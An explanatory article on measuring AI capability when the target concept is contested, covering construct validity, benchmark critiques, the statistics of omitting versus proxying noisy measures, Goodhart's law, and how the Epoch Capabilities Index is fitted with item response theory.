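# Measuring frontier AI capability when the quantity to be measured is contested

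## What does it mean for AI capability to be a contested quantity?

Measuring AI capability means putting numbers on what AI systems can do, so that people can compare systems, follow progress and predict what comes next. Most such numbers begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model (a trained AI system such as GPT-4) works through the tasks, and its score is usually the percentage it gets right. An index combines several benchmark results or other observations into one number, as a consumer price index combines the prices of many goods. A forecast gives a future value for such a number, or the date of an event, such as the year in which AI could first replace human researchers.

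Each of these numbers has a target, the quantity it is meant to measure. Some targets can be observed directly, such as the share of a given list of software bugs that a model can fix. Others, such as general intelligence and research judgement, have to be inferred from the pattern of observed scores, and statisticians call them latent variables. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, compare this with a mercury thermometer. The height of the mercury is only a score, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury. When GPT-4 gets 86% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and Claude gets 84%, no such theory links the two-point difference to intelligence.

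A quantity is contested when informed people disagree about what should count towards it. Two teams can then study the same systems, agree on every result and still publish different numbers without either making a mistake.

### From a loose idea to a score

Political scientists have the same problem with democracy, which many of them want to measure but define in different ways. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) proposed a four-level scheme to address it, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applied that scheme to AI.

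The top level is the background concept, the loose set of things people mean by the phrase. A scientist might include noticing a question worth asking, designing an experiment, getting the equipment to work, interpreting the result honestly and knowing when to give up, while a mathematician would leave out the equipment.

The systematized concept comes next. It is an explicit definition that one group adopts for its own purposes. One candidate is the ability to rebuild the experiments in a published machine-learning paper and get the reported results, given the paper but not its code. Such a definition has to explain how the capability connects to something observable, and it has to leave a good deal out. This one leaves out choosing a research question, because the paper already supplies it.

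The third level holds the indicators, which are what someone observes and scores. Stanford University's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, lists PaperBench, a benchmark that roughly fits the definition. In PaperBench, AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and are graded against a rubric. Somebody has to decide who writes the rubric, how partial success counts and how much computing time each agent gets.

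At the bottom are the scores of particular systems, say 40% for one agent and 55% for another.

A critic who rejects the 40% may be complaining that the grader marked working code as broken. That fault lies in how the definition was turned into a score, and a better grader will fix it. But a critic who says that reproducing other people's papers is not research is disputing the definition itself, so no improvement to the grader will help. Adcock and Collier wanted scholars to keep these two arguments apart. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to run them together by going straight from the loose idea to a test. Their example is mathematical reasoning. People cite the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath as tests of it, but the description of MATH starts from problem-solving ability, and that of FrontierMath from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Writing the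 definition down also lets policymakers and users join the argument about it, which they can hardly do when the concept is stated only in a scoring script.

### What more data can and cannot cure

People who call a capability "hard to measure" may mean that they disagree about the concept, or that they agree on it but have no good test, or that they have a good test whose results jump about. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, use a standard equation that helps to separate these:

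X = α + λξ + ε

X is the observed score on one test item, and ξ is the true amount of the trait. λ is how strongly the score responds to the trait, α is a constant shift, and ε is random error that differs from one measurement to the next.

Some of the uncertainty in measuring capability is sampling error, which evaluators can reduce by paying to run more tasks. Suppose a model would succeed on 60% of all tasks of a certain kind. A random sample of 100 tasks gives an estimate with a standard error of about five percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about half a point, because it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

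Suppose instead that the model saw some of the tasks during training, so its score is eight points too high. Ten thousand tasks from the same source will now give 68% instead of 60%, with a very small error bar. This error is bias, and a longer test won't reduce it. A different test, with tasks the model has never seen, would help.

Finally, suppose perfect tests show that a model succeeds at 70% of tasks that involve running experiments and 20% of tasks that involve choosing which experiments to run. Someone who thinks research is 90% running experiments and 10% choosing them would score the model's research ability at 65. Someone with the opposite weights would score it at 25. Adding more tasks would make both scores more precise but leave the 40-point gap. The equation has no term for this disagreement because it assumes that everyone uses ξ to mean the same trait.

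Evidence has some bearing on the dispute over weights. If the two scores rose together across every model ever tested, the choice of weights would seldom change which model came out ahead. The disagreement would then be harmless but still unresolved, and it could start to matter with the next model.

Real arguments about capability mix objections to the concept being measured with objections to the test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to test flexible reasoning. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) collected the reactions. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to the concept behind the puzzles, saying that nothing about them is general. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València,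 objected to the test. He suspected that it might only measure whether a model can recognise images, since older language models solved similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words. Running o3 on more puzzles of the same kind would not have resolved either objection.

### How a test misses its target

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the concept people use it to measure. Social scientists use "construct" to mean a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can fall short of construct validity.

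A test may miss part of the concept it is meant to measure, as in the Stanford textbook's example of a "reasoning" benchmark that checks only whether a model recalls facts. The score may also depend on something outside the concept. Many AI agents run inside a scaffold, which is software that lets a model search, use tools and recover from errors, and a good scaffold raises the score of a mediocre model. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same model gets different scores on the same problems under two prompt formats. One test can have both faults. A test of research ability that asks a model to reproduce papers doesn't measure how well the model chooses questions, and it rewards skill at installing old software packages, which few people would consider part of research.

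Psychologists look for such failures by checking whether tests of the same concept rank test-takers alike and tests of different concepts rank them differently. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) concludes that without both patterns, a capability such as mathematical reasoning has no independent theoretical standing, even if models recognisably solve mathematical problems.

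AI benchmarks do poorly on this check. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 whose rankings looked usable. Models' rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with their rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with their rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. The team then predicted individual answers on pairs of benchmarks, assuming first that one ability explained both and then that each had its own. Assuming separate abilities raised predictive accuracy by an average of 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark and 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The data therefore gave slightly less reason to separate reasoning from knowledge than to separate one reasoning benchmark from another.

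Scores also reflected influences other than the concepts the benchmarks were meant to measure. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model may answer "John" either because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

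Larger models tend to be better at everything, and that alone would make scores on tests of two distinct abilities rise together, as height and vocabulary do in children. Desai and colleagues say they did not correct for this general factor. They found that current scores do little to distinguish reasoning from knowledge, which is a weaker claim than that the two are the same.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 articles from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Of these 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only about two in five benchmarks therefore had a stated and widely accepted definition. Evidence that the test measures what it should appeared in 53.4% of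 the articles, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 39.3% took at least some of their material from whatever was readily available.

The low figure for statistics is striking because noise is the problem researchers know how to handle. The figure for contested definitions is less reliable, because whether a definition is contested is a matter of judgement and one primary reviewer coded most articles. Where two people coded the same article, their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect). The review also did not cover benchmarks that companies release outside the conferences.

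Bean and colleagues examined one benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. It consists of school arithmetic word problems, scored by whether the final number is right. They judged it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, though models did markedly worse on new problems of the same type, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. They were more doubtful about reading the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

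### Two kinds of index

Combining indicators raises a further question, which is whether the index estimates something that exists apart from it.

Some indices infer one underlying quantity from its effects. Psychologists call this a reflective model. In the example that *Studying Socioeconomic Status* gives, a person who is satisfied with life will tend to agree that "the conditions of my life are excellent", so the answer is evidence of the satisfaction. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, works on this assumption. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty β is

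P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the table of right and wrong answers. If the assumption holds, the choice of tasks hardly matters. According to *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, different sets of tasks will identify the same factor, a principle traditionally called "indifference of the indicators".

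Other indices follow a formative model, in which the index has no existence apart from its parts. The Apgar score, which midwives and doctors use to summarise a newborn's condition, adds up five signs that need not correlate. Socioeconomic status can be modelled either way, as *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* explains. A researcher may treat it as a hidden social position that is reflected in income and schooling, or as a resource index that consists of them.

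A practical way to tell a reflective index from a formative one is to imagine deleting a component. The reflective index would estimate the same target less precisely, whereas the formative index would now have a different target. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average gives law almost six times the weight. This is a minor flaw if one general ability drives performance in both subjects, but if the average defines what the index measures, somebody has decided, probably without meaning to, that law matters almost six times as much as chemistry.

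Disputes over a formative index are therefore about which parts to include and how to weight them, while disputes over a reflective one are about whether the single ability exists at all. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom, whose account Truong and Koyejo adopt, holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. On that view, no test of general intelligence could be valid if intelligence were a collection of separate skills. High correlations between scores do not show whether there is a single ability, because several skills that improve together or support one another can produce the same scores as one common cause.

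### Is AI capability essentially contested, or only ill-defined so far?

The idea that some disputes over words will never end comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and another for spin. Each team's supporters argue, with good reasons, that theirs are the true champions because they play the game best. Gallie thought that people contest the concepts of art, democracy and social justice in the same way.

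He set out seven conditions. The concept must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must be complex, people must be able to rank its parts differently by importance, and its standards must be open to unpredictable change. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept. He conceded that these five conditions do not distinguish a contested concept from a muddled one, in which people use one word for several things and only think they disagree. So he added two more. All sides must trace their use to a shared exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps develop what the exemplar achieved.

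General intelligence in machines meets the first five conditions fairly well. The standards have moved. According to Science News, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) first meant a computer that could do anything a person can, including making coffee, then anything a person can do at a computer, and more recently most of the economically valuable tasks a person can do at a computer. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, also finds a partial fit with Gallie's account and leaves open whether the rival camps share an exemplar. The obvious candidate is the human mind, since most definitions of AGI refer to it somewhere. Different camps focus on different features of it, such as the range of tasks people can do or how fast they learn, which is how Gallie expected an exemplar to work.

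But Aguilera Briones also argues that the leading ways of measuring AGI yield separate quantities, not rival estimates of a single one. If so, the people who disagree are not arguing about the same thing. By Gallie's own test, the concept would then be confused, and the remedy would be to replace the word with several. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) supports the opposite reading, that people lack an agreed definition of intelligence because their values conflict, which new words would not change.

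Medicine has a close parallel. Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describe how medical schools have broken doctors' "competence" into observable units, and how critics reply that these units leave out the judgement that makes someone a good physician. They write that more precise wording resolves vagueness and analysis resolves confusion, but neither will end this dispute. Because examiners must still pass or fail trainees, Bowker and Atkinson advise them to state which conception of competence they are using and to treat the pass mark as a commitment they can defend rather than a fact they have discovered.

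The answer probably varies by capability. The ability to fix a given list of bugs is not contested. "Can do research" looks partly confused, and splitting it into running experiments and choosing them removes much of the argument. People may still disagree about how much each part matters, which depends on what the measurement is for. Someone forecasting the pace of AI development may care most about the choice of experiments, while someone hiring a laboratory assistant may not. General intelligence comes closest to Gallie's description, although he admitted that even his own examples did not fit all seven conditions exactly. More benchmark results will not settle the dispute whether a concept is confused or essentially contested, but better definitions could settle it if the concept is merely confused.

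### Three options

The makers of indices and forecasts cannot wait for that. When a capability matters to what they want to measure or predict but has no agreed test, they have three options.

People building a capability index can leave out any part of the capability they cannot score. An index of research ability would then cover reproducing papers but not choosing research questions, which amounts to giving the choice of questions a weight of zero.

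Researchers can use a proxy, something easier to measure that they expect to rise and fall with the capability they care about. For example, the length of the programming tasks a model can finish might stand in for its ability to carry out a research project.

Or they can include a noisy measurement of the quantity itself. For example, they might ask a panel of scientists to rate research proposals written by different models, and put the average rating into the index even though the scientists often disagree. Which option loses the least information is partly a statistical question that depends on how large the noise is and how closely the proxy follows the target.

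## When is it better to omit, to use a proxy or to include a noisy measure?

Suppose again that research ability consists of just two skills: running experiments and choosing which ones to run. Evaluators can test the first well, but their only measure of the second is how a panel of scientists rates AI systems' research proposals. An index-maker could leave the ratings out, include them at full weight, or include them at reduced weight. Which option gives the smallest error depends on how strongly the two skills are correlated and how noisy the ratings are.

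### Three options and their errors

Call skill at running experiments X, skill at choosing them Z, and research ability, which is the target, T. For now everyone agrees that the two skills count equally:

T = X + Z

Score each skill relative to the average AI system, in units that give it a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The correlation between the skills is r. If r is 1, X gives Z exactly, and if r is 0, a straight-line guess from X is no help. The index-maker knows X exactly but has only the panel's rating of Z:

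P = Z + error

The error averages zero, has variance s and is unrelated to either skill. The best option is the one with the lowest mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the estimate of T and the true T. Since the index-maker already knows X, the whole gap comes from Z.

An index-maker who omits the ratings can still guess Z from X. The best straight-line guess is rX, which makes the estimate of T equal to X + rX. The guess misses by Z − rX, which has variance 1 − 2r² + r², so the mean squared error of omission is

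1 − r²

Publishing X alone would rank the systems in the same order, because X + rX is only X times a constant.

Adding the ratings without adjustment gives X + P. This differs from T only by the panel's error, so the mean squared error is s regardless of the correlation.

The last option starts from the guess rX and treats the rating as a correction to it. The rating differs from the guess by P − rX. Part of that difference is real skill that X did not reveal, with variance 1 − r², and the rest is noise, with variance s. The index-maker should move the guess by the fraction of the variance that is real, which is the reliability of the rating once X is known:

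w = (1 − r²) / (1 − r² + s)

The estimate of Z is then rX + w(P − rX). Its error has variance (1 − w)²(1 − r²) + w²s, which simplifies to

(1 − r²)s / (1 − r² + s)

This is smaller than both 1 − r² and s unless one of them is zero. So if the index-maker knows r and s, the discounted rating is the best of the three options.

Let s be 0.5, so that the noise has half the variance of the skill itself. The mean squared errors are then:

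| | r = 0.8 | r = 0.3 | Built for r = 0.8, used when r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the ratings and guess Z from X | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| Add the ratings as they stand | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight the ratings by reliability | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

When the skills correlate at 0.8, adding the ratings at full weight is worse than leaving them out, because X already supplies most of the information the panel could provide and the ratings add more noise than new information. The best weight is 0.42. When the skills correlate at 0.3, leaving the ratings out is the worst choice by a wide margin, and the best weight rises to 0.65. Leaving the ratings out and including them at full weight are equally good when s equals 1 − r², which for this panel means a correlation of about 0.71.

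The same calculation applies to proxies. Omission already uses one, since X stands in for Z with an error of 1 − r². For any other proxy, such as the length of the programming tasks a system can finish, the error depends in the same way on its own correlation with Z. A proxy that correlates with Z at 0.8 is about as good as a single panel with s = 0.5, whose ratings correlate with Z at 0.82. But the index-maker can improve the panel measure by spending more. Averaging the ratings of four such panels with independent errors reduces s from 0.5 to 0.125. Measuring the proxy four times as carefully would leave its error at 0.36, because it measures something other than Z.

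### What omission takes for granted

The error of 0.36 for omission depends on the estimated correlation being right. Suppose the index-maker estimated r as 0.8 from last year's systems and keeps guessing Z as 0.8X after the correlation has fallen to 0.3. Omission then has an error of 1.16 (last column of the table), which is worse than the error of 1 from assuming that every system is average at choosing experiments. The weighted estimate also gets worse, since it starts from the same guess, but the ratings partly correct it and its error stays slightly below that of full-weight inclusion.

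The averages of X and Z can also change by different amounts. If developers train hard on running experiments, the average system might gain two units of X and none of Z. The omission formula would still add 1.6 units for better choice of experiments, even though that skill had not improved. The false gain would be 0.93 units in the weighted estimate and zero with the ratings at full weight. For anyone tracking progress over time, this matters more than the table does, because the error is a bias that averaging over many systems will not remove.

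The index-maker also has to estimate r. Because nobody observes Z, the direct way is to use the ratings, but their noise lowers the observed correlation. With r at 0.8 and s at 0.5, X and P correlate at only 0.65. Someone therefore has to collect ratings for at least a sample of systems, and know roughly how noisy they are, before the data can justify leaving ratings out. Scores on existing benchmarks tend to rise together, but these benchmarks cover only abilities that somebody has found a way to test, so their correlations may be a poor guide to r.

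### What economists know about poor proxies

Economists face this problem when they estimate how much an extra year of schooling raises wages. Ability also raises wages, and more able people may stay in school longer, but the data don't include ability. If they do stay longer, a regression of wages on schooling alone attributes part of the effect of ability to schooling, which economists call omitted-variable bias. A test score could serve as a proxy for ability, though perhaps a poor one.

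McCallum (1972), in *Relative Asymptotic Bias from Errors of Omission and Measurement*, and Wickens (1972), in *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables*, compared using a proxy with omitting the variable. Aigner (1974), in *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation*, summarized their conclusion as being that a researcher who wants the least bias in large samples should always use the proxy, even a poor one.

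A later derivation in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left* (Pei, Pischke and Schwandt, 2019) shows the reason most clearly. If the proxy's error is purely random, including the proxy leaves a fraction s / (1 − r² + s) of the omission bias, in the notation used here. This fraction can never exceed one, so in this setting the proxy can't make the bias worse. Suppose we could observe T and regress it on X. The true coefficient is 1, but with r at 0.8 the regression gives 1.8 because X picks up the effect of Z. Adding P lowers the coefficient to 1.47, so 58% of the bias remains. With r at 0.3, adding P lowers it from 1.3 to 1.11.

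This is consistent with the table, where full-weight inclusion at r = 0.8 did more harm than omission. A regression uses outcome data to reduce P's weight by the right amount. At r = 0.8 it would give P a coefficient of 0.42, which is exactly the reliability weight w. The index-maker has no data on true research ability to regress on and must choose the weight some other way.

An economist would treat 1.47 as a biased estimate of what X does on its own, but it is the correct multiplier for X in an index, because X carries information about Z that the noisy ratings miss.

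When Aigner counted the variance of the estimate as well as its bias, including the proxy was no longer always better, though he still recommended it in a broad range of practical situations. Omitting the proxy can be better because each added variable makes the other coefficients less precise. Suppose Z has a tenth of the effect of X on some outcome, the rest of the outcome is noise with variance 1, and r and s are 0.8 and 0.5 as before. With 20 observations, the mean squared error of the coefficient on X is about 0.06 if the researcher omits the proxy and 0.09 if they include it. With 1,000 observations, it is about 0.007 if they omit the proxy and 0.004 if they include it. Anyone fitting weights to a few dozen AI systems is closer to 20 observations than to 1,000.

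The more serious qualification concerns the error itself. McCallum and Wickens had to restrict how the variables could move together, as Carson (1983) notes in *On the Use of Ordinal and Dummy Explanatory Variables*. Frost (1979), in *Proxy variables and specification bias*, is the usual reference for the more general case. Pei and colleagues cite it for the point that adding an imperfect control does not necessarily reduce the bias, and de Luna, Fowler and Johansson (2016), in *Proxy Variables and Nonparametric Identification of Causal Effects*, cite it for the warning that a proxy may even increase the bias. De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi (2018), in *Balanced Variable Addition in Linear Models*, likewise show that when both the shorter and the longer regression are misspecified, the longer one can be further from the truth however much data there is.

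The panel of scientists could easily cause this problem. Suppose systems that run experiments well also write polished proposals, and the polish impresses the panel, so that each unit of X adds a full unit to the rating regardless of Z. The ratings might still look sensible. But with r at 0.3 and s at 0.5, a regression that includes them gives X a coefficient of 0.46. The true coefficient is 1 and omission would give 1.3, so the proxy makes the bias worse. In an index, X + P would count X twice, and its mean squared error would be 1.5, against 0.91 for omission.

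Vianna and Rangel (2026), in *Como medir o invisível?*, explain what a good proxy needs through a popular theory that pizza orders near the Pentagon rise during a military crisis. In their example, a hypothetical analyst wants to know how the stock market affects an arms manufacturer's share price, and uses pizza orders as a proxy for the level of crisis.

- The orders have to track the crisis even after the analyst accounts for the market.
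- They must not affect the share price by any route of their own.
- Their relation to the crisis has to stay roughly constant over time.
- Once the analyst knows the orders, the market must hold no further information about the crisis.

The last condition removes the bias, but Vianna and Rangel stress that it can't be tested in the data, because nobody observes the level of crisis. They find it defensible in normal times, when a daily movement in share prices is unlikely to start a conflict, but not in a financial panic that might itself worsen international tensions. Ordinary noise also violates the condition. In the research example, X still helps predict Z even given the panel's ratings, which is why 58% of the bias remained.

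De Luna and colleagues would not call such a rating a proxy, because they keep the word for substitutes that remove the bias entirely. They treat IQ as a measure of ability with error. One of their examples of a true proxy comes from a programme for unemployed people. A case worker interviews each applicant and predicts how long that person would stay out of work without the programme. If the case worker then decides who enters based only on that prediction, the recorded facts and chance, the prediction contains all the unrecorded information from the interview that influenced the decision. The prediction is a true proxy because of how the case worker makes the decision, and nothing comparable justifies treating an index of AI capability as one.

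Researchers often have several imperfect measures of the same thing. Bollinger and Minier (2015), in *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables*, study economic growth across countries, using literacy and enrolment in primary and secondary school as proxies for a population's skills. They show that including all the proxies in a regression minimises the bias on the other coefficients, provided that the proxies measure one underlying quantity and their errors are unrelated to the other variables. The best way to combine the proxies into a single measure depends on the variances of their errors, which researchers typically don't know. A regression doesn't require them to know these variances, because it estimates the weights by fitting the growth rates. Someone building an index without an outcome to fit needs another way to set the weights.

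### Equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, offers a simple way to combine predictors by putting them on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights. Dawes called a model "proper" if it uses the weights that fit the data best, as a regression does, and "improper" if its weights come from some other source, such as these equal weights. The paper reviews comparisons on tasks such as predicting graduate students' performance from their test scores and earlier grades. Equal weights generally predicted better than expert judges with the same information. On new cases, they often did about as well as fitted weights, and sometimes better.

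Fitted weights can do badly on new cases because a regression on a small sample partly fits chance patterns in that sample. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from the sample. They also lose little when the predictors correlate positively, since most reasonable weightings then rank people in nearly the same order.

The same holds in the research example. The index-maker multiplies P by 0.82 to put it on the same scale as X, then adds the two. When r is 0.8, the sum correlates with T at 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the best possible weights and 0.95 for omission. When r is 0.3, the correlations are 0.93 for equal weights, 0.94 for the best weights and 0.81 for omission. Equal weighting is close to the best weights in both cases, and the index-maker can use it without knowing r.

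But Dawes's method still needs someone to choose the predictors and to know whether a high value of each is good or bad. Dawes could also check his predictions against the grades the students eventually got. No such outcome exists for "general capability", so an index-maker who uses equal weights is relying on Dawes's results from other fields.

### Unknown noise, drifting errors and Goodhart's law

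The weighted estimate depends on s, which index-makers seldom know, but they can be fairly wrong about it without making the estimate worse than omission. If they choose the weight using an assumed error variance, including the ratings is still better as long as the true variance is less than 1 − r² plus twice the assumed variance. With r at 0.8 and an assumed s of 0.5, this holds for any true s below 1.36. If the true s were 2, the weighted estimate would have an error of 0.47, compared with 0.36 for omission.

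Repeated measurement helps to estimate s. If two panels rate the same proposals independently, the difference between their ratings has a variance of 2s. This difference reflects only the errors that the panels do not share. If half of the error variance comes from a shared liking for confident prose, the index-maker will estimate s at 0.25 when it is really 0.5, and will give the ratings too much weight. Economists have the same worry about their data. The econometrician Jerry Hausman describes work in which he and Zvi Griliches showed how to estimate the size of an observation error and recommended asking whether the estimate is reasonable in its context.

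Errors that change over time harm forecasts more than constant errors do. A panel that always rates half a unit too high gets every system's level wrong but the growth rate right. Suppose instead that the true Z rises by 0.3 units a year while the panel grows more generous by 0.2 units a year, perhaps because newer systems write better. The ratings then rise by 0.5 units a year. A forecaster using these ratings would predict that Z will take six years to rise three units, but the correct answer is ten. Adding more scientists to the panel would only make the six-year forecast look more certain. Vianna and Rangel's requirement of a constant relation over time is meant to exclude this failure.

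Goodhart's law is one reason to expect such drift. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. AI developers compete on published scores, so including a measure in a capability index can weaken its relationship to capability in the same way.

Some of the damage can occur even when developers act in good faith. Suppose a developer builds many versions of a system and releases the one with the highest rating. If skill and error both follow bell curves, and the developer has no other information, a system rated 3 has a true Z of only 2 on average, because the winning version probably had a lucky error as well as real skill. Developers can also train their systems on the ratings. A system may then learn to write the kind of proposal that scientists like without getting any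 better at picking experiments, so that P rises and Z does not. If that happens, an index-maker can no longer use a correlation measured before the training to interpret the ratings after it.

Omitting Z doesn't prevent this. If the index contains only X, developers have a reason to work on X but not on Z, and the two diverge, as they did with the false 1.6-unit gain. The test of X can also be compromised, as the probable leak of GSM8K problems into training data suggests. A rating that developers never see, or that the index-maker changes often, should stay valid for longer.

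### When people dispute the weight of Z

All of this assumed that T is X + Z. Suppose people disagree about how much choosing experiments matters, so that

T = X + kZ

If one person sets k at 1 and another sets it at 3, all three errors in the table are multiplied by k², so the order of the options is the same for both people. Both should therefore want the same estimate of Z, and both gain from a better panel.

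The calculation can't determine k, because mean squared error is a distance from the true T and these two people have different targets. A value of 2 might be a sensible compromise, but averaging their values of k wouldn't cancel errors as averaging ratings can, because there is no true k around which 1 and 3 are scattered.

Dawes's equal weights don't resolve the dispute either, because Dawes wanted weights that would predict an outcome everyone agreed on. Setting k to 1 because it is the simplest value still means taking a position in that dispute.

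When r is 0.8, the two versions of T correlate at 0.99, so the dispute will seldom change a ranking. Even when r is 0.3, they correlate at 0.94. The exceptions are systems with uneven abilities. For example, if one system scores 2 on running experiments and 0 on choosing them, and another scores 0.5 and 1, the first leads by 2 to 1.5 when k is 1, but the second leads by 3.5 to 2 when k is 3.

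## What does an index report if it keeps to what can be scored?

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its *Overview* of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) describes a "general capability" scale that combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The index leaves out any capability for which nobody has built a benchmark that scores it between 0 and 1.

One reason to combine benchmarks is that a single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they score near its maximum. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which left little room to measure its successors. The same model scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems on which GPT-5 later scored close to 90%. Epoch AI links such benchmarks using models that have been tested on more than one of them, which lets it place a model from 2023 and a model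 from 2026 on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

### The formula, and a fit by hand

The index uses item response theory, with one more parameter than the version given earlier. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, reported as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model with C equal to D should score 50%. α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. σ is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve written out on the right, which keeps every score between 0 and 1.

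WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

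With two models fixed, anyone can do a small fit on a calculator. Rearranged, the formula is

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

On OTIS Mock AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7% makes the left-hand side −2.59 and GPT-5's 87% makes it 1.90. A rise of 4.49 over 20 ECI points gives a slope of 0.224, and the difficulty comes out at 141.5. The same steps for FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, give a slope of 0.175 and a difficulty of 156.3. Each benchmark then gives its own estimate of any other model's capability:

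| Model | OTIS score | FrontierMath score | C from OTIS | C from FrontierMath | ECI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 1% | 130 (fixed) | 130 (fixed) | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 25% | 150 (fixed) | 150 (fixed) | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 5% | 140.1 | 139.4 | 138.4 |
| Grok 4 | 84% | 12% | 148.9 | 144.9 | 145.9 |

The two benchmarks imply nearly the same index value for Claude Opus 4. For Grok 4, they imply values four points apart, so a single number has to be a compromise. The value with the smallest squared error is about 147.6, which predicts scores of 80% and 18% for Grok 4. The published value of 145.9 is lower because it also draws on Grok 4's other results.

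The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, from a grid of scores with many gaps. An earlier release had 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, enough to fill about a fifth of the grid.

Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 2% on FrontierMath instead of 1%, the FrontierMath estimate for Claude Opus 4 would drop from 139.4 to 136.8. This is a good reason for Epoch AI to include a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, though it keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including those outside that range.

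Perfect scores cause a further problem, because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. Epoch AI replaces them with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the curve puts a model that scores 99.9% about 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 99.99% about 46 points above it. According to Tim H's *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026), the choice of replacement value still matters, although a model's other scores limit its effect.

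That title refers to a change in November 2026, when Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a method that gives every capability a range of plausible values. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about one point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Such probabilities account for noise in the scores, but they are calculated on the assumption that a single ability underlies all the benchmarks and that the benchmarks are suitable for measuring it.

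### What never gets in

Epoch AI leaves out tests such as WebDev Arena that rate models against one another, as chess players are rated, because its index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1. It also keeps many cybersecurity benchmarks for a separate index.

Other capabilities, such as choosing a research question or getting better at a job over several months, are missing because nobody has a settled way to score them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complicated board game to test whether models learn from experience, and found that they struggle to. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that six models had attempted 11 realistic pieces of Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, but could not yet do the organisation's work.

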